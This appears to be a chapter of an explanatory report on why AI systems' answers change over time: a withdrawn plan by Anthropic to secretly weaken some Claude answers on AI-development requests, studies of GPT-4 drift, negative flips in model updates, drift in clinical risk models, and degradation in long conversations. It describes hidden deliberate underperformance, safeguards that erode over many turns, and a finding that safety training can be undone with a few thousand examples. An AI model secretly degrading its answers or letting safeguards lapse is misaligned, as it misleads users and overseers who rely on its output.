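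All the declines described so far were accidents or side effects. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would deliberately make some answers worse without telling the people who received them. It had just released Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights as a restricted model called Claude Mythos 5 but more safeguards. The original system card, a 319-page safety report, contained a paragraph on requests for help developing leading language models, such as help with the infrastructure for training them. Willison quotes the paragraph at length.

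Fable 5 would openly hand risky cybersecurity and biology requests to a weaker model. For AI development, it would keep answering under its own name while hidden measures limited its effectiveness. These measures could include altering the prompt, adding steering vectors (sets of numbers that push the model's activations in a chosen direction), or attaching a small trained addition to the weights. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

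The backlash began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden limits appalling and anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called them "secret sabotage" and said the limits strengthened the case that AI companies use safety as a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same research it was hindering elsewhere.

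Anthropic was concerned that Fable 5 could help other developers build equally risky systems faster, without equivalent safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a written rule would not stop the people most willing to break it. Keeping the safeguard secret also makes it harder to evade. A determined user who sees a refusal can reword the request until it gets through, but one who receives a weak answer may not realise that a safeguard caused it.

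The same secrecy misleads honest users. Classifiers make mistakes, and a researcher whose harmless request set one off would have had no way to know it. One poor reply would not have revealed the safeguard, because answers vary from run to run. She might have blamed her own prompt or decided the model was bad at the task. Anyone testing Fable 5 on this kind of work would have recorded the safeguard's effect as a limit of the model.

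The company backed down the day after the release. A spokesperson apologised, told Goldman that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff", and warned that users might see more false alarms while engineers refined the classifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026, revised 11 June) describes the replacement. In Anthropic's apps, a request that sets off the safeguard now goes to the latest Opus model, and the user sees a notice of which model answered. The API by default blocks the request and returns a reason, which the customer's software can record.

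Anthropic described the hidden safeguard in a public document on the day of release, so it was not a silent update in the usual sense. Yet nobody could tell whether it had affected a particular answer. A clinic that knew the provider weakened 0.03% of answers would still not know which summaries to check before trusting them.

### The same name tested twice

Researchers outside the companies have compared versions of a model released under the same name. The best-known comparison, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, covers the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One task was to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4 got 97.6% right in March and 2.4% in June, which many people misread as proof that the model had become stupid.

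Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied within days in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). They pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would get full marks and one that always answered "not prime" would get none, even if neither could do the mathematics. In their view, the March version tended to guess "prime" and the June version tended to guess "not prime".

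In the same study, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had begun putting formatting marks around its code. The marks make code easier to read in a chat window, but they stop it from running if a user copies them too. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that the test counted this as a failure without checking whether the code inside the marks was correct.

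Narayanan and Kapoor argued that people had mistaken a change in behaviour for a loss of capability. A model's capability is what it can do when prompted well, and its behaviour is what it does with a particular prompt. Fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, can change behaviour a great deal while leaving capability much the same. Narayanan and Kapoor did not conclude that users had imagined their difficulties. Someone who has spent months learning which prompts work may find that those prompts no longer do, which makes the tool less useful to her until she finds new ones.

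In a later version of the study, Chen and his colleagues added numbers that were not prime. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%, about the same as guessing. They attributed part of the fall to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. This also fits the distinction between behaviour and capability, since a model that skips the steps may still be able to do them. Whatever the cause, a company whose software sent that exact prompt every day would have received less accurate answers.

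A comparison over time also needs a measure of how much one version disagrees with itself. According to Kaplan, Chen and his colleagues reported figures of 2.8% and 7.0% for this. He considers these the closest published equivalent to his own practice of comparing two samples from an unchanged model. The fall on prime numbers is far outside that range, but a shift of three or four points might not be.

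In a newer study of safety in long conversations, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API alias. According to Kaplan, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test. Anyone still relying on the first result would have been wrong about the model's behaviour and could not have told from the name that it had changed. Kaplan adds that none of the studies of this kind he reviewed gives the smallest change it could reliably detect. A complete reversal is harder to dismiss as noise than a small shift, but comparing two dates cannot show when the behaviour changed or which layer was responsible.

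### Why providers keep changing their systems

Many changes correct faults that it would be irresponsible to ignore. The May update to GPT-5.5 Instant made it much safer on sexual content involving minors, and few people would want OpenAI to keep the old version just to suit users' habits. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which replaced GPT-5.5 Instant for paying subscribers, made roughly 60% fewer factual errors on OpenAI's difficult test prompts, including medical ones. A clinic that refused all updates would have missed that improvement.

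The other main reasons for changes are cost and speed. All three Claude Code changes were meant to reduce waiting, computing or the number of words. In a post about GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes how it gets more output from the same hardware by balancing the load between servers, reusing stored results and rewriting kernels. It also uses speculative decoding, in which a method that needs less computing drafts several tokens and the main model checks them. Engineers generally intend such work to leave the answers unchanged, and customers get lower prices and shorter waits. But it alters the same kind of software that caused Anthropic's 2025 faults, and even a correct new kernel can round numbers differently.

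Providers have several reasons for not announcing a change, some more defensible than others. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be too subtle to need an announcement. Anthropic did not know about the memory bug, so no disclosure rule could have made the company announce it. With Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately hid the safeguard's effect. A provider may also keep a trial quiet because people who know they have the new version may judge it differently. And if a provider that constantly adjusts its servers announced every change, users could miss the few that matter.

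That last argument is a reason to announce only some changes, but it hardly justifies silence about a deliberate change to weights, prompts or reasoning effort. The provider knows when it made such a change. It may not know the effects, as happened with the word limit in Claude Code, but the date alone would help a customer whose results had suddenly become worse.

### When users only think a system has got worse

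People also report declines that no update explains. In July 2023, when many users were complaining about GPT-4, Peter Welinder of OpenAI denied that the company had made it dumber. He suggested that people who use a model more heavily start to notice faults they had missed. This is plausible, since users tend to start with easy or impressive tasks and move on to harder ones. But he offered it as a hypothesis, and he had an obvious interest in people believing it.

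In a better-documented case from that winter, users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy and was leaving work unfinished. OpenAI replied in December that it had not updated the model since 11 November. The following month it released a version intended to reduce the laziness, so the fault was real. But if the model seemed to get lazier in the first week of December, new weights were probably not the cause.

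Chance alone will produce many such impressions. Suppose that a system completes 80% of tasks, never changes, and has 100,000 users who each give it ten tasks a week. In any one week, about 3,300 users will see it fail on at least half of their tasks. A few will post about it, and others who have had a bad week will agree with them. Users who had unusually good results are unlikely to post about them.

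A provider that sees such posts every week can easily dismiss the ones that are right. Anthropic took the early complaints about Claude Code for ordinary variation, and its own tests showed nothing wrong. The company says it could find the faults because users sent reports through the product or posted specific, reproducible examples. If the clinic suspects that its summariser has got worse, it will therefore make a more convincing case by sending the vendor an old note with its summaries from March and today than by reporting that staff have lost confidence in the tool.

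## Why an update that is better on average can still break what users rely on

Suppose the clinic does send the vendor an old note with two summaries of it, one from March that mentions the patient's penicillin allergy and one from today that doesn't. The vendor may reply that the new version scores higher on all its tests. The clinic and the vendor can both be right, because an update can fix more cases than it breaks and still break ones the clinic depends on.

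### How training for one task changes others

Because a language model uses the same weights for every task, further training on one task can change its answers on others, and ordinary training has no step to prevent this. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that when a team trained all the weights of Qwen3-14B on mathematics, the model improved on the kind of problem it was trained on, but its score with thinking mode on fell from 0.458 to 0.222 on AIME, a set of competition problems. Models of similar size kept their scores when the team froze the original weights and trained a small add-on instead. The training runs also differed in other ways, so the add-on may not be the whole reason.

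Even a change of tone can have side effects. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training for warmth made models less reliable and more sycophantic, even though the warmer training answers were produced under instructions to preserve every factual detail.

Further training can change how a model responds to inputs unrelated to that training. In *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026), researchers gave a model extra training in coding, then collected its one-word answers to unrelated prompts, chosen because the original model was nearly undecided on them. They trained another copy of the original on 5,664 of these answers, and it gained 5.34 percentage points on a coding benchmark over a matched control. The coding training had evidently shifted the first model's unrelated answers systematically, although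 the method worked less well for some other tasks and models.

Training a new model from scratch also changes which inputs are misclassified. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both labelled 78.3% of the test images correctly, yet they differed on 10.4%. If each classifier alone is right on half of those, replacing one with the other introduces errors on about 5% of the images while average accuracy stays the same.

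### Counting what an update breaks

A case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong is a negative flip. Suppose an update raises the summariser's accuracy from 90% to 92% on 1,000 notes, like this:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

Yan and colleagues define the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that flip from right to wrong, here 40 in 1,000, or 4%. Other researchers divide by the 900 cases the old version got right, which gives 4.4%. The vendor measures 20 more notes correct overall, but the clinic now has errors in 40 notes that the old version got right. Those 40 are half of the new version's 80 failures, and they occur where staff have no reason to look for them.

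The new version causes fewer flips because it shares some errors with its predecessor. If the two versions failed independently, we would expect 0.9 × 0.08 × 1,000 = 72 flips. Yan and colleagues use this comparison to separate compatibility from accuracy, since a model that makes fewer errors will usually cause fewer flips anyway.

Flips are common in real updates of language models. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab had models grade how well a passage answers a search query, and compared the grades with human judgements (*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, 2026). They kept the prompts fixed and changed only the model. With a simple prompt, moving from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 raised agreement with the human judges but turned 5.7% of judgements from right to wrong. The small update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 turned 2.3% from right to wrong.

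Replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini broke 28.0% of judgements, meaning that the older model got them right and the newer one got them wrong. Yu and colleagues describe this figure as a share of the judgements that GPT-4o Mini had got right, but agreement fell by 20 to 22 points from a starting level between 56% and 60%, which is possible only if the 28% is a share of all judgements. On that reading, GPT-5 Mini got wrong nearly half of the judgements that GPT-4o Mini had got right. With a longer prompt that made the model check a list of questions before grading, the same replacement slightly raised agreement but still broke 11.5%. An update that works well for one customer is therefore only weak evidence that it will work well for another who uses a different prompt.

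Some of the flips in such counts may come from variation between runs. When Yu and colleagues repeated their Gemini tests three times, overall agreement barely changed, but individual judgements may still have flipped.

Averages are even less informative about summaries. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 1 and Llama 2 on summarising conversations, after training both for the task. The average score, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, hardly changed (32.1 and 32.3), but 49% of the summaries scored lower with Llama 2. This count includes tiny declines, and word overlap does not show whether a missing word was important, such as the name of a drug.

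It would help if users could tell which cases an update might break. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs of "flips", cases the old model got right and the new one got wrong, in six updates of small open models. In one flip, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. On multiple-choice questions, flips were concentrated where the old model had been unsure. On programming tasks, the old model's confidence was often little better than chance at predicting flips, so checking only the hard cases would not protect a user.

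Replacing other components can also cause flips. *RAGFlip* (2026) counts the queries that get worse with a new retriever, the component that finds documents for a model to use.

### Trustworthiness scores across twelve models

Buyers often rely on published scores for truthfulness, bias and safety, and may assume a score for one version holds for the next. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *The Moving Target* on twelve open chat models, covering three successive generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. Each model answered the same 200 items from each of five benchmarks, under three prompt wordings.

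From one generation to the next, scores changed by 8.00 percentage points on average, up or down. To see how much of this chance could explain, Fan and colleagues simulated models whose true scores never changed, and got an average difference of 2.22 points. Of the 40 changes they measured, 19 were declines. The Qwen results, in percent, show how little one generation's scores can reveal about the next:

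| Benchmark | Qwen1.5-7B | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 42.5 | 51.3 | 24.7 |
| BBQ (social bias in answers) | 40.7 | 65.0 | 43.0 |
| ToxiGen (toxic text) | 71.3 | 66.0 | 61.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes) | 50.5 | 58.3 | 54.5 |
| XSTest (when to refuse) | 74.2 | 65.5 | 63.7 |

The figures are better evidence of change than of how trustworthy any of these models is. Four of the five tests were non-standard versions, and two of those used labels derived from simple rules. Fan and colleagues compressed the models and limited each answer to 64 tokens, even when the prompt asked for reasoning first, so some declines may reflect trouble with the format. The models have at most 12 billion weights, and the audit did not cover commercial services. Some newer generations were also larger, but the average change was still 7.68 points where the size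 stayed the same.

Fan and colleagues did not keep the answers to individual items, so nobody can count the negative flips. Mistral's three TruthfulQA scores were 50.8%, 51.2% and 50.0%, which could mean that its answers stayed the same or that many flips cancelled out. The audit supports the researchers' modest recommendation to attach each score to an exact version and date and to measure again when a new version appears.

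### What people learn about a tool's mistakes

After an update, what users know about a tool's faults can be out of date, as Ferrario and Hatherley describe. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studies how this affects the decisions people make with the tool. A workshop version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), gives the example of a doctor who has learned to trust an AI's predictions about elderly patients. The developer then raises the AI's accuracy from 95% to 98%, but the new version makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may make wrong decisions about some of these patients.

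To test the idea, Bansal and colleagues built an online game in which paid players decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer each time. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the right answer computed, which earned nothing. The researchers assigned the true answers at random, so players could not get better at the task itself and could learn only in which cases Marvin was wrong, for example on blue squares.

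Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a player who always accepted would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). A player who knew exactly when Marvin was wrong would earn 3.2 cents per object. After 75 of the 150 objects, some players received an update that made Marvin 85% accurate, which raised the maximum to 3.4 cents. In this game, knowing where the tool fails is worth far more than the extra accuracy.

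For one group, the update only removed errors. Marvin might still fail on small blue squares, for example, but no longer on large ones. These teams did better than teams with no update. For another group, the updated Marvin was more accurate overall but failed on objects it used to get right. Because players had to learn the new pattern of errors, these teams did worse than teams that kept the less accurate version.

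Bansal and colleagues measure this property with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. For the summariser in the table, the score is 860/900, or 95.6%. They tested simple prediction programs by training one version on 200 examples and the next on 5,000. The extra data made every program better at ranking cases by risk, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.76 down to 0.40, the lowest for one that predicted deaths in hospital. The 0.40 needs some caution, because a new version that loses 60% of the old one's correct answers can match its accuracy only if the old one was right at most 62.5% of the time. The program may have become better at ranking patients while getting more yes-or-no predictions wrong.

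The game is artificial, and its steep penalty is designed to make unexpected errors matter a lot. Yu and colleagues, Echterhoff and colleagues, and Sheng and Lu have since found many flips in language models, but they counted answers and did not test how people coped. It is therefore unclear how much an incompatible update harms people who work with a chatbot. They may find its errors harder to learn even before an update, since a language model's failures seldom follow a rule as simple as "blue squares".

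### Training a new version to keep old successes

Developers can make an update more compatible by changing what they reward in training. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty for errors on cases the old version had got right:

total penalty = ordinary penalty + λ × penalty on those cases

A larger λ makes the new version more compatible. In their tests, developers could gain some compatibility with almost no loss of accuracy, but each further gain reduced accuracy by more.

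Yan and colleagues trained new image classifiers to imitate the old one, giving six times as much weight to the training images it had labelled correctly. Negative flips fell from 6.44% to 2.35% of images, while the error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. When they raised the weight to 21 times, the error rate reached 33.55% and negative flips were more common than without imitation. Combining 16 classifiers in each version cut negative flips to 1.70% and also reduced errors, but it took 16 times as many parameters, which is impractical for a large service.

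MUSCLE, developed largely at Apple, applies the idea to language models. Developers attach a small trainable add-on to the new model. For each token in the training text, they check whether the model with the add-on predicts it correctly. If it does, they train the add-on towards the new model's probabilities, and if not, towards the old model's. On a test of choosing how an everyday scene continues, this cut negative flips between Llama 1 and Llama 2 from 10.3% to 6.1%. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 79.5%, possibly because the add-on combined what the two models had learned.

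The add-on worked less well when the old model was poor. Phi 1 solved 3.4% of a set of school mathematics problems and Phi 1.5 solved 30.0%. The add-on lowered Phi 1.5's accuracy to 27.0% and hardly changed the number of flips, since Phi 1 had few correct answers to preserve. Echterhoff and colleagues also warn that the method could pass on the old model's biases, but they did not test for this.

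Later work deals with more specific causes of flips. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) concerns classifiers that gain new categories. Each addition pushes the existing categories closer together, so a small shift can change an answer that was once confident. Keeping the old categories further apart prevents many flips, but the model may then learn the new ones less well. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) adds the ability to decline unanswerable questions about images. The answering model stays the same, and a separate check can replace its answer with a refusal. The developers set the check's threshold by measuring how many correct answers it would replace on images they had held back.

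Repair after training may also be possible. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that later training can change how a model interprets a question while the knowledge needed to answer it stays in the weights. Two thousand examples were enough to shift the interpretation in either direction. This also means that someone could easily undo safety training.

Another option is to run both versions and send risky requests to the old one. Sheng and Lu tried this with the riskiest 10% of requests. Of the three updates they discuss in detail, only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, or about three of 164 programming problems. In the other two, the old model's mistakes roughly cancelled out or outweighed the flips it prevented.

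The clinic depends on its provider to use such methods, and the provider doesn't know what each customer has learned. An update is compatible with one clinic's habits if it adds no errors on the kinds of notes where that clinic trusts the system, but compatibility with everyone's habits requires no new errors anywhere, which is rarely achievable. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adjusted updates to individual users and on average achieved a better trade-off between compatibility and accuracy, but the benefit varied widely among users.

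### Whether users should simply adapt

An obvious objection to choosing a more compatible but less accurate update is that people should learn how the new version behaves, as they do with a new colleague or a redesigned website. The disruption is temporary, while the lower accuracy affects everyone for as long as the compatible version stays in use. In Bansal and colleagues' game, performance dropped after the update but then stabilised as players learned the new errors.

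But those players learned after every object whether they had been right. The clinic's doctors get no such feedback when a summary omits an allergy. People also don't reliably notice a decline on their own. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. It also cites Pareek and colleagues, who found that telling users about an update could help repair their trust after failures. However, the clinic's doctors could not work out which notes to check just from being told that the system had changed.

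Retraining users is a fuller version of this remedy. Bansal and colleagues accept that retraining can complement compatibility, but doubt that it can be a substitute. Developers may update the tool too often for busy experts to keep relearning it, and developers often can't summarise clearly how its errors have changed.

How quickly people adapt matters as much as whether they do. Suppose the clinic handles 1,000 notes a month and installs the earlier example's update, which fixes 60 notes in 1,000 and breaks 40. Staff catch 90% of the errors they have learned to expect and 10% of the others. With the old version, 10 of the 100 errors each month slip through. In the first month after the update, 40 slip through, made up of 4 of the 40 familiar errors and 36 of the 40 new ones. If staff then learn the new pattern completely, 8 slip through each month. The update causes 30 extra missed errors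 in its first month and prevents 2 in each later month, so the clinic needs 15 more months to break even.

Suppose the vendor instead offers a more compatible update that reaches only 91%, fixing 15 notes and breaking 5. On the same assumptions, about 13 errors slip through in the first month and 9 in each month after that. After three more months, the total number of missed errors is back to what it would have been without the update. The 92% version would miss fewer errors in each later month, but it would need 27 of those months to make up for its worse first month, and most providers will have replaced the model by then.

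### When compatibility is worth lost accuracy

The figures in this example are invented, but they illustrate when it makes sense to give up some accuracy for compatibility. It does when people have used the tool long enough to know its faults, rarely discover the errors they miss, and receive updates often. Compatibility matters much less to a clinic that is just starting to use the summariser, because its staff have no habits to disturb. A programmer whose tests catch old and new errors equally well should usually prefer the more accurate model.

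Going back to the old version to avoid flips can also break what users rely on. In Yu and colleagues' tests, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 broke 6.7% of judgements, but moving back broke 21.8%. Llama 3.1 was much better at the task, so anyone who relied on its extra successes would lose them.

The case for compatibility is weakest for the old version's mistakes. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that when a new model can't give a right answer, it should at least be wrong in the same way as before, because users may have found ways to cope. That makes sense for a summariser that always misspells a drug's brand name. But if the old version sometimes changed a dose, users' familiarity with the fault is no reason to keep it, since a new doctor who doesn't know about it could harm a patient. Providers should also stop a model from complying with dangerous requests, even though some users will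 have relied on that behaviour.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a way to judge such cases. They weigh ordinary failures, such as wasted staff time, against a system's benefits. For severe harms, such as a serious clinical error, they set a maximum acceptable probability, and no benefit elsewhere can justify exceeding it. By this standard, the clinic could accept an update that makes some summaries clumsier but reduces factual errors. It should refuse one that pushes the rate of omitted allergies above its limit, even if average accuracy rises. If the old version already exceeds that limit, the clinic should stop relying on it for those notes, even if no compatible replacement is ready.

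## How behaviour drifts when the model itself has not changed

Even if the clinic refuses the update and its provider changes nothing else, the summaries can still get worse. This year's notes may differ from the ones the model learned from, or a good summary may have to include different things because medicine has changed. The model's input may also contain more than the note. If a doctor has been talking to the system for an hour, the software sends her earlier messages and the model's replies along with the note.

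### When the world moves away from the training data

Data drift is a change in the inputs a model receives, and concept drift is a change in the relation between those inputs and the right answer. If the clinic hires a doctor who uses unfamiliar abbreviations, the inputs change, but what counts as a good summary of a given note stays the same. If researchers discover that a common supplement interacts dangerously with warfarin, the notes may look the same as before, but a summary that omits the supplement is no longer good enough.

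A model can seem to fail when only its inputs have changed. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a suicide-risk model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. In its first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one who had suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide within 30 days. The number jumped to 136 in February 2021, when the hospital began applying the model to a much broader group of patients. Among the original group, it stayed at about 22.

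The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) provides a larger and less clear-cut example. Every week, its Care Assessment Needs algorithm estimates the probability that each of more than five million veterans will be hospitalised or die within 90 days. It uses logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a patient and converts the total into a probability. The formula was built from 2016 data, and the VA put it into use in January 2019. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025), by Kolla, Linn and colleagues, applied the unchanged formula to the records of each December from 2016 to 2020, then checked which patients had been hospitalised or had died by the following March.

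Several VA offices treat the highest-scoring 10% of veterans as high-risk. In the first year, 18.3% of that group were hospitalised or died within 90 days. The figure was still about 18% for scores from December 2018, but fell to 15.7% for December 2019 and 14.3% for December 2020. Kolla and colleagues estimate that the algorithm wrongly flagged 18,288 more veterans in the last year than it would have at the original error rate. Yet overall accuracy was 89.9% in both the first and last years, because most correct predictions are for veterans the algorithm rightly leaves unflagged.

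Both kinds of drift were present. Nineteen inputs shifted noticeably, including hospital admissions, office visits and some laboratory results, but retraining the formula without them did not reduce the decline. The actual rate of bad outcomes also fell, from 3.8% in the first year to 3.0% in the last, while the average predicted risk was 3.7% in both years, so the same predicted risk corresponded to fewer deaths and admissions.

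That fall explains nearly all of the extra false alarms. In both years, the top tenth contained about 48% of the veterans who went into hospital or died. If an algorithm always flags a tenth of patients and fewer patients have bad outcomes, more of the flags will be wrong even if it ranks patients as well as before. Kolla and colleagues link the drift mainly to the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed how people used hospitals. But something else probably contributed, because the largest fall in any one year came with the scores of December 2019, whose 90-day period ended in March 2020, when the pandemic had only begun to disrupt American hospitals.

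### When a prediction changes the outcome

Checking predictions against outcomes becomes harder once doctors act on the predictions. Suppose a model identifies patients who are unlikely to survive an operation, and surgeons stop operating on them. When developers built the model, 80 in 100 such patients died even with surgery. A better technique would now reduce this to 30 in 100, but the surgeons still don't operate, and 80 in 100 die of their illness. The model still looks accurate, although it now greatly overestimates the risk of dying with surgery. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyses models that stay accurate after deployment while causing harm in this way.

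A model can also look less accurate because people act on its warnings. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the blood pressure holds, and the warning looks like a false alarm. A hospital that judged the model only by how often its warnings came true might switch it off even though they were helping patients.

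Real figures are often ambiguous in this way. Davis and colleagues also followed a Vanderbilt readmission model. In the final year, actual readmissions may have begun to fall relative to predicted ones, which could mean that the hospital was preventing readmissions or that the model had begun to overestimate them. In the VA's case, feedback is unlikely to be the main explanation, because bad outcomes fell by about a fifth among both flagged and unflagged veterans, and extra care for the flagged group would not have helped the others.

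A hospital can separate the two explanations only if it records who received treatment because of an alert. Even then, other changes can make the task harder, and *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* ranks four situations by difficulty. In the easiest, the hospital introduces a new treatment together with the alerts. In the hardest, new guidelines or tests also change who gets treated without an alert.

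### Monitoring, recalibration and retraining

Recalibration adjusts a model's probabilities to match recent outcomes. Multiplying every veteran's risk by about 0.8 would have brought the VA's average prediction down to the actual rate. But it would have left the ranking unchanged, so the VA would still have flagged the same top tenth of veterans, and the same share of those flags would have been wrong. To change that share, the VA would have had to flag everyone above a fixed recalibrated risk instead of the top tenth, and so flag fewer people.

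Retraining can also correct how a model ranks patients. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts on arrival which emergency department patients will need a bed. The original version was trained on data from 2016 and 2017 and averaged 83.0% accuracy over the next six years. Retraining it every six months raised this to 85.9%, and retraining every three months brought no further gain (85.7%). The original version's accuracy was slightly higher in the later years than on its training data, but its average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42. A hospital using the model to plan beds would have missed this error if it monitored only accuracy.

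Not everyone can use these remedies. Davis and colleagues point out that a small hospital may have too few cases to distinguish drift from chance, and that the licence for a commercial model may forbid local recalibration. Retraining on outcomes that treatment has already improved can also make a model rate its highest-risk patients as safe. Retraining is itself an update, so it brings its own negative flips. The clinic can't retrain a rented language model, but it can compare a sample of new summaries with the notes each month and explain new abbreviations in the prompt.

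### How earlier turns become part of the input

At each turn of a conversation, the software sends the language model the exchange so far, including the model's own replies, because the model's weights do not store it. The model then continues that text. The question "Is she allergic to anything?" is therefore part of a different input at turn 20 than at turn 1.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on 15 models and six kinds of task, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. They took complete instructions and had a simulated user reveal them piece by piece. In one conversation, the user asks how long it will be until Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The user mentions only in later turns that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

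Average performance was 39% lower when the models received the instruction in pieces over several turns than when they received it all at once. Models that received all the pieces as a list in one message kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording did not cause the drop. A model's score in its best runs of a task fell by 16% on average, while the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled. In a smaller test with two models, splitting the instruction over two turns was enough to cause the problem. The models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with guesses and then build on those guesses. Setting the temperature to zero helped little, since one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

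Newer models still have the problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison with five models and found losses ranging from 13.7 points out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22.4 for the small model Qwen3-14B. They then replayed the conversations, replacing each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures, though some of these reversals may be ordinary run-to-run variation. Padding the replacements to the original length made almost no difference to the average effect, so the benefit came from removing the content of the old replies rather than from shortening the conversation. Removing the replies improved the models' use of software tools but made their programming worse.

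Mistakes have more time to accumulate in longer tasks. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models in eight-turn conversations, in which a model first wrote a program and then revised it as the requirements changed. In 40% to 73% of tasks, depending on the model, the program lost behaviour that had worked earlier, and later turns rarely restored it. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, though part of the fall may be because follow-up questions are harder.

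The most effective countermeasure is to start again. Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then paste the result into a new conversation. Judging by the 95.1% figure, this can work well when the consolidated request is complete. Restating everything at the end of the old conversation recovered only about half of the loss for the two models they tested, and repeating earlier information at every turn recovered less than a third. However, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents and found at least one that kept nearly all of its single-message performance.

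### How instructions lose influence

A language model can also follow the instructions in its system prompt less closely as a conversation gets longer. The model weighs the tokens in its input through a mechanism called attention, which divides a fixed total among them. As the conversation grows, that total is divided among more text, which can leave a smaller share for the system prompt. Researchers call this attention decay, and it is a plausible but not established explanation.

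Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, tested whether reminders help models stay in character. They told four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns, half of them the student's. After every four turns, four models rated the student's symptoms in those turns on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6. Some of the drop may have come from the conversations moving on to other subjects, because each rating covered only the latest four turns.

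The researchers gave some reminders at three fixed points and others only when the ratings had moved too far from their starting values. Repeating the whole description of the student slowed the later decline by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22% to 27%. After each scheduled reminder, the score briefly held roughly steady, then dropped by about five points over the next four turns. The best method used another model to compare the student's recent behaviour with the starting point and write a specific correction. This slowed the decline by 87%, but the average still fell from 26.6 to 18.9, partly because much of the drop came before the first correction.

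### Safeguards and a shifting persona

Safety training can weaken in the same way. On 26 August 2025, after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, OpenAI later reported that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. In May 2026, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* described further changes to address risks that emerge over time.

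In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of shift inside three open models. They recorded the models' activations while the models played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and while they answered as themselves. The average difference between the two sets of activations gave a direction, the assistant axis, which the researchers used to measure how far a reply had moved from the model's usual helpful character. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to that character in coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI.

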